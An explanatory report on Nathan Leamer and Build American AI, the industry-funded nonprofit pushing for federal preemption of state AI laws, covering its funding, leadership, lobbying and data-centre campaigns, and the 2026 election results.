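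The rulings do not block what Leamer wants from Congress, because both dealt only with the limits of an agency's power. They matter more for President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, which directed the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC would first have to show that Congress had given it authority over AI developers. A statute would avoid that problem. In 2026 a Republican and a Democrat released a draft of one, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they presented in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

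Airline deregulation is a better precedent for Leamer than broadband. In 1978 Congress reduced federal regulation of the industry and expressly preempted state regulation of fares, routes and services, but federal safety rules remained in force. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress usually replaces the state laws it preempts with a federal rule, and that major preemption laws have typically had support from both parties. When food companies sought relief from differing state labelling laws in the late 1980s, Congress set strict national rules and let the states enforce them.

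## What is Build American AI, and what has Leamer done there?

Build American AI is the nonprofit advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC network that launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The nonprofit followed in October. The super PAC would spend on the 2026 midterm elections, while Build American AI would run advertising about AI policy, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. The organisers planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring and seemed ready to target politicians who favoured state rules.

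The exact date of Leamer's appointment is unclear. He was executive director by 24 November 2025, when he spoke to CNBC for the group.

### The people in charge

Three of the four people at the top of the two organisations came from Targeted Victory.

| Person | Position | Connection to Targeted Victory |
|---|---|---|
| Zac Moffatt | Co-head, Leading the Future | Co-founder; now also an executive at its parent company, Stagwell |
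| Josh Vlasto | Co-head, Leading the Future | None known |
| Jill Barclay | President, Build American AI | Former managing director |
| Nathan Leamer | Executive director, Build American AI | Former vice president of public affairs |

Vlasto used to work for two New York Democrats, Andrew Cuomo and Chuck Schumer. The network spends on Democrats through Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. Barclay's title comes from company filings, and Transformer describes Leamer as running the nonprofit. How Barclay and Leamer divide the work is not public.

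Several of these people had also worked on the cryptocurrency industry's political campaigns. Vlasto is a spokesman for Fairshake, the industry's super PAC network. Barclay was treasurer of an organisation that funded attacks on politicians sceptical of crypto. Another former Targeted Victory executive, Josh Arnold, now lobbies on AI for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders are among Leading the Future's largest donors. Leamer had worked at Moffatt's firm before he took a job in Moffatt's network. This connection probably helped him get the job, although his time at the FCC and his contacts in Congress would have been useful anyway.

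### The money

Leading the Future told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and began 2026 with $70 million in cash. By April the announced total had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). These totals cover both the super PACs and the nonprofit, so they do not show how much Build American AI received.

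According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the super PAC $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Other donors include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

Build American AI's only known contributor is the super PAC Leading the Future, which had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. The super PAC gave its affiliates another $13 million in the first quarter of 2026, but all of it went to three political committees, according to Axios' breakdown. Yet Build American AI had about $50 million in cash by the end of August, a hundred times the known contribution. The rest may have come from the super PAC's donors, from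 AI companies or from later transfers within the network.

That was probably more than the political committees had. Sataua puts their combined cash at $34 million in October, so by then most of the network's money may have been in the one organisation that could keep its donors private. Counts of election spending also leave out the nonprofit. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, put direct pro-AI spending on candidates at more than $29 million, excluding 501(c)(4) groups.

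Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this violated federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept. The allegation is against the super PAC, not Leamer's nonprofit, Build American AI. It is unknown whether Build American AI pays Targeted Victory, as American Resolve did.

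### The campaign for a national standard

On 24 November 2025, Leading the Future began a $10 million campaign to persuade Congress to override state AI laws. The plan combined ads on television, digital and social media with 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices that week, according to *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, Newsio's repost of a CNBC report. That would average about 19 calls per member of Congress. It is unknown whether the campaign reached its target.

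Transformer credits Leamer with overseeing the advertising. He told CNBC that there was "broad public demand for congressional action and a uniform national approach to AI". Calls organised by a campaign are weak evidence of public demand, because their number depends on how hard the campaign works to find callers. It is unclear which organisation paid for what. Build American AI is known to have received $500,000 from the super PAC that year, which would have covered only a twentieth of the budget.

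The week before, on Tuesday 18 November, Leamer posted a photograph of himself at the White House and wrote that he had come to discuss "the need for a national AI framework". The same day, President Trump posted on social media calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Transformer places the visit shortly before Trump's post, while CNBC gives only the day.

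Leamer's visit is good evidence that the group had access to the White House, but there is no evidence that he changed anyone's mind there. The administration had already endorsed a limited form of preemption in its AI Action Plan, and Republicans in Congress were already looking for a way to attach a ban on state AI laws to a spending bill. A draft executive order against those laws surfaced the same week as the visit, so officials had probably been writing it before he arrived.

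Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, disputed the group's case on CNBC that morning. Bores had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill requiring safety protocols from the largest AI companies, and Leading the Future had made him its first election target. He agreed that the country should eventually have a federal standard, but he objected to stopping the states from acting before Congress had agreed on one.

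Transformer found that neither Build American AI nor its affiliates had set out in detail what a national AI standard should contain, although they had supported efforts to overturn state laws. Some of the group's advertisements called on Congress to act, but apart from the privacy policy, Transformer found only one mention of regulation on its website, in a template letter to legislators: "let’s clear away unnecessary regulations". Someone who signed up because they wanted Congress to regulate AI could have ended up supporting the removal of regulations instead.

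The push in Congress failed in December. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws later that month, and Build American AI applauded it, according to Moore's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026). The group still needed a statute. By May 2026, the group and Leading the Future were looking for allies in the next Congress who would pass one, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026).

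### Supporters and influencers

Build American AI also wrote a questionnaire asking candidates for their views on AI policy. Transformer compared it with the work of Stand With Crypto, a group run by a Targeted Victory vice president, which graded candidates on their support for the crypto industry. It is unclear whether Build American AI published grades of its own.

Stand With Crypto also recruited supporters who wrote to and called their representatives. Build American AI had signed up more than 500,000 people by early 2026, and Leading the Future's leaders later claimed nearly a million, whom they described as grassroots advocates. Using data from Google and Meta, Transformer calculated that Build American AI had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on recruitment advertisements by the beginning of March. If most of the first 500,000 people came through those advertisements, each sign-up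 cost about a dollar. The advertisements invited people to leave their contact details to help the American industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home.

Transformer thought the list contained plenty of real people, but doubted that many were strongly committed to the cause. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, went too far in calling it "vaporware", a term for products that companies advertise but never deliver. The list could be useful even if few supporters act. If only one in fifty of the first 500,000 called Congress, it would get 10,000 calls. Stand With Crypto's list also let the crypto industry present its demands as those of ordinary voters, which made them harder for politicians to dismiss.

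In May 2026 WIRED reported on a campaign that paid social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about Chinese AI. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises WIRED's findings and links the influencers to Build American AI. The campaign reportedly encouraged the influencers to discuss how China's progress could threaten American jobs, data privacy and national security.

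Leamer made a similar argument under his own name in his Daily Wire op-ed at about the same time. As executive director he was responsible for the group's work in general, but there is no documented evidence that he recruited influencers for this campaign, approved their payments or wrote their material.

Paying people to express a political opinion is legal and common. The concern is that viewers who do not know about the payment will take the message as the influencer's independent view. The Washington Post had raised a similar concern about Targeted Victory's campaign against TikTok.

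### The dispute over hidden influence

Brendan Fischer of the Campaign Legal Center, which tracks money in politics, told Transformer that "a small group of megadonors" was pressing candidates in both parties to adopt the industry's agenda regardless of what voters wanted. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the AI industry was widely disliked but had unlimited resources. Build American AI has a harder time answering this criticism because its donors are anonymous.

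Moffatt and Vlasto present their network as a response to an existing campaign against AI. They told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that "a vast force" was trying to slow AI adoption and keep American workers from its benefits, and that they would be the "counterforce". When Build American AI was starting, they told Axios they would promote AI's opportunities and challenge "misinformation being spread by ideological groups". Leamer made much the same argument when he attacked Transformer's funders.

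They are right that the other side has money. Public First, the network that includes Carson's group, wants stronger safeguards. It has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, the target of Leamer's Daily Wire op-ed. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores in his 2026 run for Congress, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. It also has a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Transformer also pointed out that Public First Action claimed to be fighting "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

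The main difference is that Anthropic has publicly acknowledged its contributions. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the company gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money not go to elections. No comparable donor to Build American AI is known. A well-funded opponent gives the industry a good reason to campaign, but it does not explain why the donors should be anonymous. Moffatt and Vlasto's statements do not address the anonymity, and representatives of their two organisations did not answer Transformer's questions about the supporter list.

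### The data-centre campaign

On 31 August 2026, Build American AI announced a campaign in support of data centres, the large buildings of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. The campaign would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and expand as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. The group planned to spend on advertising, local organising, research, press coverage and public education, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. It had $50 million in total cash at the time, but how much of that went to this campaign is unknown.

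Data centres had become a problem for the industry. Moore cites polls in which three-quarters of Americans said they would oppose one near their homes. In Kansas, candidates in both parties' primaries for governor had discussed a moratorium on building data centres. They had also become an issue in Ohio's Senate race and Wisconsin's race for governor.

At about the same time, Trump wrote that communities should reject data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). Build American AI was more careful, saying that construction "must benefit communities first". It praised the approach of Texas governor Greg Abbott, who was requiring companies to pay for their own infrastructure. Abbott had also just slowed construction by pausing new connections to the electricity grid until an audit was complete.

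Another industry group, the Data Center Coalition, has funded advertisements claiming that data centres already cover their own energy costs. Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Moore that data centres usually did not cover the cost of the new power plants they need, and that all customers shared some of the cost of transmission lines. Build American AI's position, that companies should pay for what they use, is easier to defend, but state regulators would have to enforce it.

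Build American AI wants Congress to take AI rules away from the states, but it also offers Colorado, Georgia and Texas as examples for other states to follow on data centres. These positions can be compatible, because a data centre uses local land and electricity while the same AI model is available everywhere. Colorado is still a surprising choice, because its broad AI law was one of the best examples for Leamer's argument against state regulation.

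Some of the network's donors had a direct interest in the campaign. OpenAI was planning a large data centre in central Ohio and a $15 billion one in Port Washington, Wisconsin, and its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the super PAC's largest donors. There is no evidence that he or his wife gave to Build American AI itself.

Moore also reports that a construction trade group paid Leamer's consulting firm, presumably Fixed Gear Strategies, more than $150,000 in 2024. The group is the firm's only client on record. Builders may profit from data centres, but the payment came well before the campaign, and there is no known connection between the two.

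### The November 2026 elections

Along with the data-centre campaign, Build American AI announced a new super PAC, Building the Future, to support state and federal candidates. It said it was focusing on issues rather than particular races for now. By election day, Building the Future and American Mission had together spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. It is unclear how much each spent.

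The industry spent more on Graham's race than on any other competitive general election, but she lost by 51.1 to 46.7 per cent. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had used the industry's support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, a Republican who lost in Montana. In Florida, Think Big spent about $260,000 supporting Democratic congressman Jared Moskowitz, who kept his seat.

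Leading the Future had done better in the primaries. Of the 28 candidates it had backed by then, 25 had won, one had lost and two were awaiting their elections, according to a news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. It spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who lost New York's 12th District primary in June. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an obvious ally.

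A high success rate may mean little when a super PAC chooses candidates who were likely to win anyway. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Crypto accounted for about two-thirds of the $250 million White studied, so the finding is less informative about AI alone. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public hostility to data centres and AI.

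Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". But most of the Republicans its own side supported in the closest races also lost, including Scott Singer, Moskowitz's opponent. Republicans did badly overall, and voters may have rejected many of these candidates for reasons unrelated to AI.

The ballot measures on data centres are better evidence of what voters thought about the issue. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures, according to Stan. The results show how much opposition Build American AI faces as it prepares for the 2027 legislative sessions. They do not show that its advertising failed, because its campaign had been running for only two months and it is unclear whether the group worked on any of these measures.

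Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million. Build American AI's remaining cash is not public. The latest dated source confirming Leamer as executive director is Moore's article of 3 September 2026. Whether he still held the post in December is unconfirmed.
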